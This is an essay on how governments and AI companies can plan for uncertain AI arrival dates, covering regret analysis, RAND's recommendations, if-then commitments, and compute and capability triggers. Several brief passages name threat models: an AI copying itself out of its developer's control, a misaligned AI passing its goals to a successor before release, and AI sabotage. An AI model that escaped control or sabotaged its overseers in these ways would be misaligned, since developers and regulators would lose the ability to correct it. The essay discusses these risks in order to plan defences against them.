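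Analysts usually predict the future first and then recommend the best response to it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe two ways this goes wrong. People may argue about the forecast and never get to the solutions, or they may trust the forecast and choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. Robust decision making starts from the plan:

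1. The decision-makers list their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of possible futures on a computer.
3. They look for what the futures in which a plan fails have in common.
4. They compare ways of fixing the weakness, revise the plan and test it again.

In 2007 a water agency in southern California used the method to check a 25-year plan that had ignored climate change. RAND ran the plan through 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, costs and the agency's own performance. In about 120 of them, the total cost was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan did very badly only when three things happened together: the amount of rain and snow declined by at least 10%, less of that water soaked into underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

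RAND then tested a version with the same first steps, but in which the agency would check the gap between supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if it grew too large. That change alone cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also recycled more water and stored more for dry years. This version failed in 25 cases. Even customers who doubted climate change could support it, because they didn't have to accept a climate forecast.

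The method can also show which assumption a disagreement depends on. Before Congress renewed federal support for terrorism insurance, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury expected renewal to cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that, without renewal, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that renewal would save taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation.

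AI policy is harder to test this way. The water agency had a reasonable model of its own supplies, but nobody has a tested model of how a law would affect transformative AI. Running a poor model a thousand times doesn't improve it, so a government may learn as much from working through a few rough cases.

### Three policies and three arrival dates

Suppose a government can wait, build capacity now by hiring experts and developing tests, or restrict AI development now. This table uses invented numbers for the total harm under each policy, including the cost of the policy itself, so 0 is the best possible result.

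| Policy | Early arrival | Middle | Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −100 | −20 | 0 | 80 |
| Build capacity now | −40 | −8 | −5 | 20 |
| Restrict now | −20 | −15 | −30 | 30 |

Regret is the gap between a policy's result and the best result available in the same future. If AI arrives early, restriction has the best result, −20, and building capacity has a regret of 20. If AI arrives late, waiting has the best result, 0, and restriction has a regret of 30. A government that wanted to minimize its maximum regret would choose building capacity. A government that wanted the best worst-case result would instead choose restriction, which never scores below −30.

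Now suppose early arrival has a probability of 50%, and middle and late arrival have 25% each. Restriction now scores slightly better on average (−21.25) than building capacity (−23.25), and waiting scores −55. If the remaining probability is split evenly between middle and late arrival, restriction and building capacity tie when the chance of early arrival is about 44%.

A planner's choice of policy can depend on how much she trusts a forecaster's record. If giving more weight to the forecaster with the better record raised her estimate from 35% to 50%, she would switch from building capacity to restriction.

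### Ord's objection to minimising regret

In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Toby Ord objects to letting anticipated regret guide decisions. If he spent three and a half years writing a book and transformative AI arrived while the publisher was typesetting it, he would feel terrible, but the book could still have been a good bet when he began. He thinks people avoid slow projects partly because they fear feeling like "a chump", and he says no textbook on rationality recommends choosing that way.

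Ord is talking about a feeling, whereas minimising the largest regret is a formal rule that does appear in textbooks. His objection still applies to the rule, because the rule ignores how likely each future is. At a 50% chance of early arrival, following the rule means choosing capacity over restriction, which leaves the government 2 units worse off on average. At 90%, the rule would still favour capacity, and the government would be more than 16 units worse off on average.

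The problem comes from looking only at the largest regret. If the government averages its regrets using the same probabilities, it gets 9.25 for restriction and 11.25 for building capacity, the same 2-unit difference as before.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which policy the rule selects. Suppose someone proposes a total ban on AI development, which scores 0 if AI would otherwise have arrived early and −50 in the other two cases. Its largest regret is 50, so the rule excludes it. But the ban is the best policy for early arrival, so adding it raises the largest regret from building capacity to 40. Restriction's largest regret is still 30, so the rule now selects restriction, although the scores for restriction and capacity haven't changed.

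A defender of the rule can reply that the 50% was never trustworthy. If it is only a guess, so is the 2-unit advantage that depends on it. A government in that position can compare the policies across every probability it finds credible:

| Chance of early arrival | Build capacity now | Restrict now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −9.9 | −22.3 | Build, by 12.4 |
| 40% | −19.9 | −21.5 | Build, by 1.6 |
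| 60% | −26.6 | −21.0 | Restrict, by 5.6 |
| 90% | −36.7 | −20.3 | Restrict, by 16.4 |

If every probability from 10% to 60% is credible, building capacity is safer because it could be at most 5.6 units worse than restriction, while restriction could be as much as 12.4 units worse than building capacity. If the credible range is 40% to 90%, restriction is safer. The reply therefore works when nobody can pick one probability, but the government still has to judge which probabilities are credible, and forecasts can help.

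An analyst using robust decision making would also look for a better policy. Suppose the government builds capacity now and prepares restrictions that take effect only if warning signs appear, and the results are −25, −9 and −7. This policy's largest regret is 7, and its expected result at a 50% chance of early arrival is −16.5. It beats all three original policies whenever that chance is between about 9% and 74%. If the signs appear in time and the government acts on them, most of the argument about regret no longer matters.

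### How RAND sorts AI policies

Sarma and colleagues recommend much the same mixture in RAND's 2026 study of AGI forecasting. Language models did the primary drafting under human direction, but the policy chapter presents arguments rather than new data, so readers can judge it without having to trust the drafters much.

The study compares the consequences of two mistakes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators may respond chaotically. If it arrives in 2050 and governments prepared in the 2020s, they will have paid early for experts, testing and monitoring, which are useful anyway. This seems to favour preparing for early arrival.

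But the harm from preparing too much is easy to underestimate, partly because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Compliance costs can favour large companies over start-ups, and restrictions can block defensive uses of AI. The study warns that people can use the threat of catastrophe to justify almost any spending. If a preparation does 19 units of good when AI arrives early and wastes 1 unit when it arrives late, it breaks even at a 5% probability of early arrival. If hidden losses raise the waste to 10 units, the break-even probability rises to 34%.

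Sarma and colleagues therefore separate policies by how much they depend on the arrival date:

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Government expertise, testing of AI systems, tracking of progress, international forums | Now, whatever the forecast |
| Research funding, training and computing infrastructure | Continuously, whatever the forecast |
| Protection against dangerous abilities | When tests show the ability, before the system is on sale |
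| Help for displaced workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change, using programmes set up in advance |
| Strict safety requirements in the near term | Now, but only if early arrival is likely enough |

For security, they advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous ability does far more harm than starting a testing programme too early.

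The labour ministry has to start some preparations before people lose their jobs. Better unemployment insurance, retraining and benefits that move with workers between jobs can take years to legislate and set up. The ministry can create those programmes now and decide later how much to spend on them.

A policy that works well for any AI arrival date can still be a bad one for people with different aims. RAND's study recommends funding AI research continuously so that the United States keeps its lead in AI. Someone who thinks fast progress is the main danger could accept every forecast in the study and still oppose the funding.

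The study also argues that officials make little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether a policy would change that chance. Forecasts made under different policies would be more useful. If a testing law were forecast to cut the chance of a serious AI accident from 20% to 15%, for example, a ministry could compare that reduction with the cost of the law. However, the study notes that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. If they are right, many of the preparations it recommends won't be ready in time, so it advises starting now with the quickest.

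### Amodei's case from the trend

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), bases his case for new laws mainly on growth that has already happened. He says scaling laws have more than a decade of evidence behind them, and that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass a law, so a law written only for current AI will end up applying to far more capable systems. He also forecasts that if the trend continues for only another year or two, the result will probably be AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

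Amodei saw the trend but waited before asking for binding rules. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected that AI might one day escape human control or help people make biological weapons, but it couldn't tell what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. It concluded that developers should first have to disclose their safety procedures and tests, and report serious incidents. It supported laws of this kind in California and New York in 2025 and in Illinois in early 2026. Anthropic meant the disclosures to supply evidence for more precise laws later.

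In his view, that evidence now exists. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that AI could threaten the computer security of banks, infrastructure and governments, and he thinks biological risks may follow soon. He wants AI regulation to work like aviation safety. If a model was trained with more than a set amount of compute, qualified outside testers would examine it for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Its power would cover only those four dangers, with protection against political favouritism.

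Amodei thinks governments may eventually need stricter rules if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he doesn't want to write those rules yet. His approach is close to the fourth policy in the invented example, because both have the government prepare first and restrict more as the danger becomes clearer.

Amodei applies the same reasoning to medicine, where he worries that regulators will be too slow to approve good products. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through approval. AI may soon be able to predict whether a drug is toxic, which could make some animal tests unnecessary. He suggests that regulators decide now what proof they would need to accept such a prediction, so that they can use the method as soon as it works. They could set this standard without forecasting when the method will be ready.

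Anthropic has a commercial interest in much of this. A large company can pay for outside testing more easily than a small competitor can, and the export controls Amodei supports hold back Chinese rivals. Faster drug approval would make AI more valuable to pharmaceutical companies. Anthropic also drafted a testing bill and promised substantial money to support both the bill and a separate plan for displaced workers. However, the bill would let the government block Anthropic's own models, and outsiders can easily check several of the facts cited. Lawmakers can take the argument seriously and still have someone other than Anthropic write the tests.

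A drawback of his sequence is that it takes time. Amodei worries that governments' first steps are already at least a year behind AI's progress. If Congress took two years to pass a testing law, time horizons would grow 64-fold at Kokotajlo's estimated pace before the tests began.

### Laws written too early

Amodei's caution comes partly from Anthropic's own safety policy. He says that when the company sets itself fixed requirements for future models, it will probably spend 95% of its compliance effort on unimportant ones and miss some of the largest risks. Laws are harder to revise than company policies, so he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risks.

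A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but by the time people understand its effects, it may be too widespread to change. Policy analysts call this the Collingridge dilemma.

Early laws can also lock in categories that soon stop making sense. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of laws that label all AI in insurance or hiring "high-risk". An insurer may use one system to decide whether to pay a claim and another to turn scanned forms into text. A law that treats them alike would burden the harmless system, and it might misclassify tasks nobody has invented yet.

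American encryption policy shows the harm a premature restriction can do. The federal government feared that criminals would hide their communications, so it limited exports of encryption software and proposed that every product include a way for officials to read private messages. It also opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan tell this history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). This is only one case, and they also mention that Americans accepted more government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

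### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments should base restrictions on the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Neither method works for AI catastrophe, so the published probabilities are personal judgements. They often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable citizens can reject.

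Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better at withstanding harm, whatever its source. A government could pay experts to find weaknesses in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids. It could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also help against terrorists who don't use AI. Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government would also be useful on almost any view of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "no regret" policies, meaning they help in every future. In the table's terms, though, even a useful policy has some regret if the money would have done more good elsewhere.

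The main alternative to resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan consider is nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on releasing model weights. Nonproliferation has partly worked for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to make. But the methods for building AI are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan think that models anyone can download are only months behind the best. If secrecy is the main defence, one leak or one cheaper training method could defeat it.

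A head start of a few months can still help. Suppose hospitals need two years to secure their systems against a new kind of attack, and access limits keep the necessary AI from criminals for six months. The hospitals then face 18 months of danger instead of 24. Most of the protection still has to come from securing hospitals faster. Kapoor and Narayanan accept such short delays and regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention.

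Cybersecurity gives Kapoor and Narayanan's argument some support. For years, free software has found certain kinds of vulnerability at a scale no human could match. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, so security improved. But in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could shut down leading websites. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that government action might have reduced the damage, and that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again.

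Resilience depends on many agencies passing budgets, sharing information and working together, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American federal government is bad at this. If it builds capacity so poorly that resilience's result for early arrival falls from −40 to −60, restriction has the smaller maximum regret. In that case, restriction also has the better average whenever early arrival is more likely than about 29%.

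The other difficulty is that some measures help only if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI. They want governments to encourage competition and the open release of models, so that defenders everywhere have good tools. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend proceeding cautiously while preparing to change course. A government deciding whether to encourage open models therefore has to judge how likely superintelligence is. Their other proposals don't require that judgement, and even people who fear superintelligence have reason to support them. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience is a core part of competing in AI, so people needn't be sceptical about superintelligence to support it.

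### When visible risk comes too late

Others think Amodei's plan would take effect too late. Amadori replies in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, because restricting its deployment won't prevent a catastrophe. Amadori works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

Ord argues that if a company uses a misaligned AI to build the next one, the first may pass its goals on to its successor. This could happen during development, before the company releases either AI, so a government that could only block releases would have no chance to intervene.

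Rapid progress could also remove the smaller accidents that governments usually learn from. Early cars were slow and rare, so people saw some of the dangers before fast cars became common. Ord warns that if AI research fits five years of progress into one, society may skip the systems that would have done serious but manageable damage, and so miss the chance to learn from them what to regulate.

These objections are strongest against waiting for an accident. Amodei would act when tests reveal a dangerous ability, which can be well before anyone uses it to cause harm. His plan would address more of Amadori's criticism if the outside testers examined each model before the company used it for its own research. That change still wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the tests could miss the danger, or that training the model is already too risky.

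For such a person, the disagreement is about how likely the harm is and how large it would be. Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for a restriction when the harm is only predicted, when the rule burdens people who didn't cause it, and when officials bypass the normal legislative process. A worldwide limit on AI development would certainly meet the first two conditions. Its supporters therefore need to show that a catastrophe is likely enough, or bad enough, to justify the limit anyway, and they can't show that from the trend in capability alone.

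### What companies can plan for

A company can revise its own rules faster than a legislature can, so it risks less by writing them early and in detail. But it can also quickly weaken them when a competitor gets ahead.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that the leading companies' policies concentrate on preventing harm. They describe how a company will test a model and when it will withhold the model, but include little about what companies, governments and infrastructure operators would do together if prevention failed. For example, nobody has agreed how serious it would be, or who should respond, if an AI copied itself out of a company's control but could not improve itself further.

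Mengesha proposes a public registry based partly on robust decision making. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do in them, what would prompt them to act and what resources they had set aside. Reviewers could then find gaps before a crisis, without the organizations having to agree on how likely each scenario was. For example, if an AI company expected its cloud provider to shut down a runaway system, but the provider planned to wait for a government order, both would learn of the mismatch in time to fix it.

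Companies have weak incentives to plan well. Suppose a safeguard costs a company 10 units and prevents 30 units of harm, of which only 6 would fall on the company. Society as a whole gains 20 units, but the company loses 4, so it will probably skip the safeguard. Many companies also prefer vague commitments, which leave them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing or government contracts, and making companies post a bond that they lose if they don't act as promised.

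Cooperation can suffer when people don't know where danger begins. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. AI companies face similar uncertainty because none of them knows which model will be the first dangerous one. They may find it easier to keep promises about specific actions than to agree on how much caution is enough. The analogy is imperfect, since a few companies that know one another can negotiate in ways that players in an experiment usually can't.

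### Officials and the convenient date

Officials can use a wide range of forecasts as an excuse to plan for whichever date suits them. Ord wants them to prepare for each date that experts find credible. In his volcano comparison, if the volcano might erupt within a year or after ten, the town below it needs an evacuation plan for the first case and should start building earthworks for the second. If it only plans an evacuation, it may waste ten years in which it could have protected its buildings.

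The same applies to diplomacy. Ord thinks a treaty to delay superintelligence may become politically possible only after several years, and that countries will be more willing to sign if researchers have found a safer way to get the benefits of AI. His example is the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who is working on such an alternative. This work will probably have been in vain if transformative AI arrives next year, but if it takes eight years, a treaty might depend on someone having started now.

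Robust decision making can expose a convenient assumption. Lempert and colleagues recommend asking what people would have to believe to prefer one option over another. In the invented example, waiting is the best policy only if the chance of early arrival is below about 8%, even if middle arrival is impossible. A minister who waits is acting on that belief, even if she has not said so, and a parliament can ask her to defend the figure. It can also ask a minister who wants immediate restrictions to defend a figure, since preferring restrictions to building capacity requires a chance of early arrival above 44% if the other two dates are equally likely.

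Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, is struck that people in some governments expect AI soon, yet hardly anything happens as a result. Ord thinks governments' neglect of the possibility that AI arrives early is a bigger mistake than the overconfidence about short timelines he sees among his friends and colleagues.

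## Setting triggers for action in advance

A trigger is an observable result, chosen in advance, that sets off a prepared action. It lets a government put off a costly step without arguing the whole question again when the evidence arrives. A minister who wants to wait and one who wants restrictions now may never agree on the odds, but they might agree on what to do if AI passes a particular test.

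### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes promises of the form "if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model or stops developing it.

His main example was an AI that could advise a terrorist on making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagined someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the AI's advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10%, the developer could release the model only in a form that kept determined users from extracting the advice. The developer would also have to store the model's weights where terrorists were very unlikely to steal them. A developer who could not do both should not even keep the model.

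People with very different timelines can sign such a promise. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year expects safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never come expects to pay for little more than some tests. Transformer, a publication about AI, pointed out the same idea in a proposal by prominent researchers, who wanted governments to match possible abilities and harms to policy responses in advance. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (December 2024), Karnofsky suggested six abilities that might deserve such commitments. He is married to Anthropic's president and has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

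By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this kind. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into High and Critical levels, and Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels. As Mengesha describes them, these levels tell each company when to strengthen its safeguards. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and has four thresholds:

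| If AI could | Anthropic plans to |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its filters and security at least as strong as they are now |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend the protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection |
| Commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Publish its assessment of the AI's abilities and behaviour, and of its own monitoring |
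| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams | Log all critical AI development, check the logs with AI and carry out ambitious security research |

Beside these plans Anthropic lists stricter measures that it thinks the whole industry should take, but it does not promise to follow them alone.

### Where to put the trigger

A trigger has to come early enough for the prepared action to take effect. Suppose a safeguard has a lead time of T months and must work by the time AI reaches danger level H. If ability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) during the lead time. The level h at which work must start therefore satisfies h × 2^(T/d) = H, so

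h = H ÷ 2^(T/d)

Suppose a government decides it needs a testing law in place before AI can complete month-long software tasks half the time, which is a time horizon of 167 hours. The law will take 24 months to prepare. If time horizons double every four months, they will double six times in that period, so work must start when the time horizon reaches 2.6 hours (167 ÷ 64). If they double every seven months, work can wait until the time horizon reaches 15.5 hours.

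| Lead time | Trigger with 4-month doubling | Trigger with 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 59 hours | 92 hours |
| 12 months | 21 hours | 51 hours |
| 24 months | 2.6 hours | 15.5 hours |
| 36 months | 20 minutes | 4.7 hours |

This calculation doesn't require an arrival date for transformative AI. It does require a forecast, but only of growth over the next two years. Two officials whose median arrival dates are 2030 and 2050 will get the same trigger if they agree on the danger level, the lead time and that two-year growth rate.

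The government in this example has already missed its trigger of 2.6 hours, which GPT-5 passed in August 2025 on METR's revised tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May 2026. Getting from 16 to 167 hours takes 3.4 more doublings, which would last until about June 2027 if each takes four months, or about April 2028 if each takes seven. A law begun in December 2026 would take effect in December 2028, too late in either case. The government should still pass it if the danger will last, but it also needs a measure it can finish in about six months, such as a testing agreement with the main companies.

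### When the calculation goes wrong

The trigger is very sensitive to the growth rate, because the doubling time is in the exponent. These are the results of getting it wrong in the 24-month example:

| Doubling time the government assumed | Actual doubling time | When the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 months | 18 months early |
| 7 months | 4 months | 10 months late |

In the late case, time horizons are about six times the danger level when the law takes effect. If each month late does five times as much harm as each month early, the government should use the earlier trigger whenever it thinks fast growth is more than 26% likely. If the two errors are equally harmful per month, the threshold rises to 64%.

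Growth can also speed up after work has begun. Suppose the government starts work on the law when AI reaches 2.6 hours, and after a year the doubling time falls from four months to two. AI then reaches the danger level in month 18, six months before the law takes effect. This is a realistic worry because METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace.

A modest error in the danger level matters less. If the true level is 42 hours instead of 167, about a quarter as high, AI reaches it two doublings sooner, which is eight months at the faster rate. But if nobody knows which ability is dangerous, or whether time horizons measure it, the formula only makes a guess look precise. A government could then use several plausible danger levels and tie the cheapest preparations to the lowest.

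Measurement errors can also put an AI on the wrong side of a trigger. METR's change of tasks alone moved GPT-5 from just below the 2.6-hour trigger to well above it. The later 15.5-hour trigger is no easier to use, because it is close to the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks.

Risk can rise even while measured AI capability stays the same. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between two countries to pause advanced AI. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so either could progress faster if it secretly broke the agreement. At the start, a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. After two years, it would need only 5.7. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth keeping only while this catch-up time is at least 6.9 months, which holds until month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to month 32. These numbers come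 from an invented scenario, but the same problem would arise in any pause that lets computing power grow. A government that tracked only the most capable known models would see no change while its time to respond fell by half.

### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute as a trigger, because developers can estimate it before training starts. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the model's dangers and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. A developer whose training compute grows fivefold a year takes about 17 months to get from the European threshold to the Californian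 one.

As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same abilities with less compute, so capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. If algorithms improve threefold a year, developers can match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP a year later and 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024, a third of the European threshold. To keep covering the same abilities at that rate of improvement, the EU would have to cut its threshold by two-thirds every year. But leading developers also use more compute each year, so the law will cover more models that are ordinary for their time.

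Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide whose models to examine more closely, but it doesn't reliably show whether a model is dangerous. Amodei's proposed law uses compute roughly this way.

### Tests of ability

A capability test measures the danger more directly, but the most informative tests are often impractical. The ideal way to test whether AI can guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be to have novices try it. A safer version uses a harmless germ that presents similar difficulties, but it is expensive and takes months. Most tests therefore set much easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. An AI that does badly on an easy test is probably far from having the dangerous ability, but if it does well, testers have learned little and need a harder test.

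AI often passes these easy tests soon after researchers write them. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a set of expert-level questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the human expert score of around 90%. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s, so the test could no longer separate them. Some scores may also be too high because the questions had leaked into the training data. In one study, GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option 57% of the time.

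Testers can also underestimate an AI, because better instructions, extra training or new tools may bring out an ability that the first test missed. Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer, so that a company acts when tests suggest the ability is near instead of waiting for proof. Anthropic once used a fixed sixfold buffer in effective compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and a sixfold buffer lasts about eight months. Anthropic dropped the fixed number in 2024 because it thought testing was too immature to justify one.

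Results may also come too late. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, sometimes publishes much later, and skips some important models. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published measurement. Someone relying on its chart should add the expected delay to the lead time. If a company uses a model internally for four months before outsiders see a result, the 24-month law needs a lead time of 28 months, and the trigger falls from 2.6 hours to 1.3 hours.

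Outside testers also depend on the companies for much of what they know. When METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it ran a few tests itself over ten business days but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic's policy sets a fairly short deadline of 30 days for publishing an analysis when an unreleased model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, but the 30 days start only when the company decides that the model does.

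### AI's share of research, and observed harm

AI's contribution to AI research gives earlier warning than its effects on the economy, since faster research leads to more capable models later, but it is hard to decide what to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. By May 2026, its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it merged, according to Long Yue (2026) of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic had by then easily passed a trigger of "AI does half the work" if the work is writing code, but probably not if it includes choosing research directions. A usable trigger therefore has to list the tasks and specify who counts them.

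Observed harm is the hardest trigger to dispute, but it usually comes latest. It suits harms that build up through many small incidents, which Karnofsky thinks are often too hard to anticipate. It also suits the labour ministry, if the help is ready before the trigger is met. It is a bad choice for biological weapons, where a single incident could be catastrophic.

False alarms are a problem for every kind of trigger. Mengesha warns that they damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed warnings let harm accumulate. A planner can reduce both problems by using a sensitive, easily measured trigger to start an investigation and a stricter one to impose restrictions. For example, crossing a compute threshold could prompt testing, and the test results could determine whether the company may release the model.

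### RAND's indicators

Sarma and colleagues suggest five things for officials to track, each connected to something forecasters disagree about:

| Area | What to watch | What it would help settle |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of problem | Scores on tests that AI can't pass by memorising | Whether current methods are enough |
| AI research | Share of tasks that AI has largely automated, and its part in finding new research directions | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
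| Economic value | Productivity, and use of AI beyond trial projects | How quickly abilities change the economy |
| Compute and spending | Cost of training runs, and whether ability keeps rising with them | Whether larger models bring diminishing returns |
| Security | Tests of cyberattack, biological and autonomous abilities | Whether AI can carry out an attack as well as describe one |

They also give two examples of results that should make anyone expecting late arrival reconsider. One is AI that can complete several-week software projects without help, and the other is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

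Sarma and colleagues would use the indicators to prompt reassessment, and warn against treating them as automatic "trip wires" that commit people to a response. AI has passed professional examinations and reached huge numbers of users very quickly, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to specify a threshold in advance, argue about what it means when AI reaches it, and may need a response that nobody foresaw.

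Their caution is sensible for broad policy, but a government that promises only to reassess can do so repeatedly without acting. An automatic delay until officials have checked the safeguards seems better for a narrow danger with a known remedy, such as a model that gives usable advice on weapons. The company then has to wait while officials judge the context.

### Anthropic's November decision

Anthropic wrote a forecast into one of its triggers. Under its policy, it reaches the threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress to be twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, meaning two years of progress in one. For example, if effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.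 Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was below twofold, but its private version was less clear. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

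*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares what Anthropic told investors in three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

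| Date in 2026 | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | METR | Models plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed it already |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in its prospectus | Anthropic has met it, on expected progress |

Anthropic's two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where its research is heading. Still, informed people disagreed about whether a company had passed its own threshold, even after METR had spent 11 weeks there. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not passed it.

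Including expectations can allow earlier action. A measured trend shows that research has sped up only after the research has happened, and some of the safeguards for this threshold take months to build. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. It finished on 6 October, after seven and a half months. If it had started on 10 November and worked at the same pace, it would have finished in late June 2027.

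The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check an unpublished forecast. Anthropic's prospectus leaves out which future models the company means, how much acceleration it expects and when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions. A company that wanted to avoid its obligations could keep forecasting slightly less than a doubling, and one that wanted to impress investors could forecast slightly more. Nothing public shows that Anthropic did either, but outsiders couldn't easily tell if it had.

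A better forecast-based trigger would specify who makes the forecast, what is being forecast and how likely it has to be. For example, a company could promise to act when an outside evaluator gives at least a 30% chance that the pace of progress will double within six months. The threshold should come from the break-even calculation, which gives 30% if preparing unnecessarily loses 3 units and failing to prepare when necessary loses 7. The evaluator could publish the probability without revealing the company's secrets, and people could later compare its forecasts with what happened.

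Once the threshold is met, Anthropic must carry out its plans for security, monitoring and outside review, but meeting it doesn't by itself oblige the company to stop training. Anthropic's policy requires a delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it can't make a strong case that its own is safe. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have a comparable model can make a strong case for safety, and it hasn't matched their precautions.

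### When companies change their own rules

Many people doubt that a company will keep a promise that becomes expensive. Anthropic's record of changes gives them some support:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An AI's ability to copy itself and adapt without help leads to further evaluation, and no longer automatically to stricter safeguards | The abilities it had first considered would not need those safeguards |
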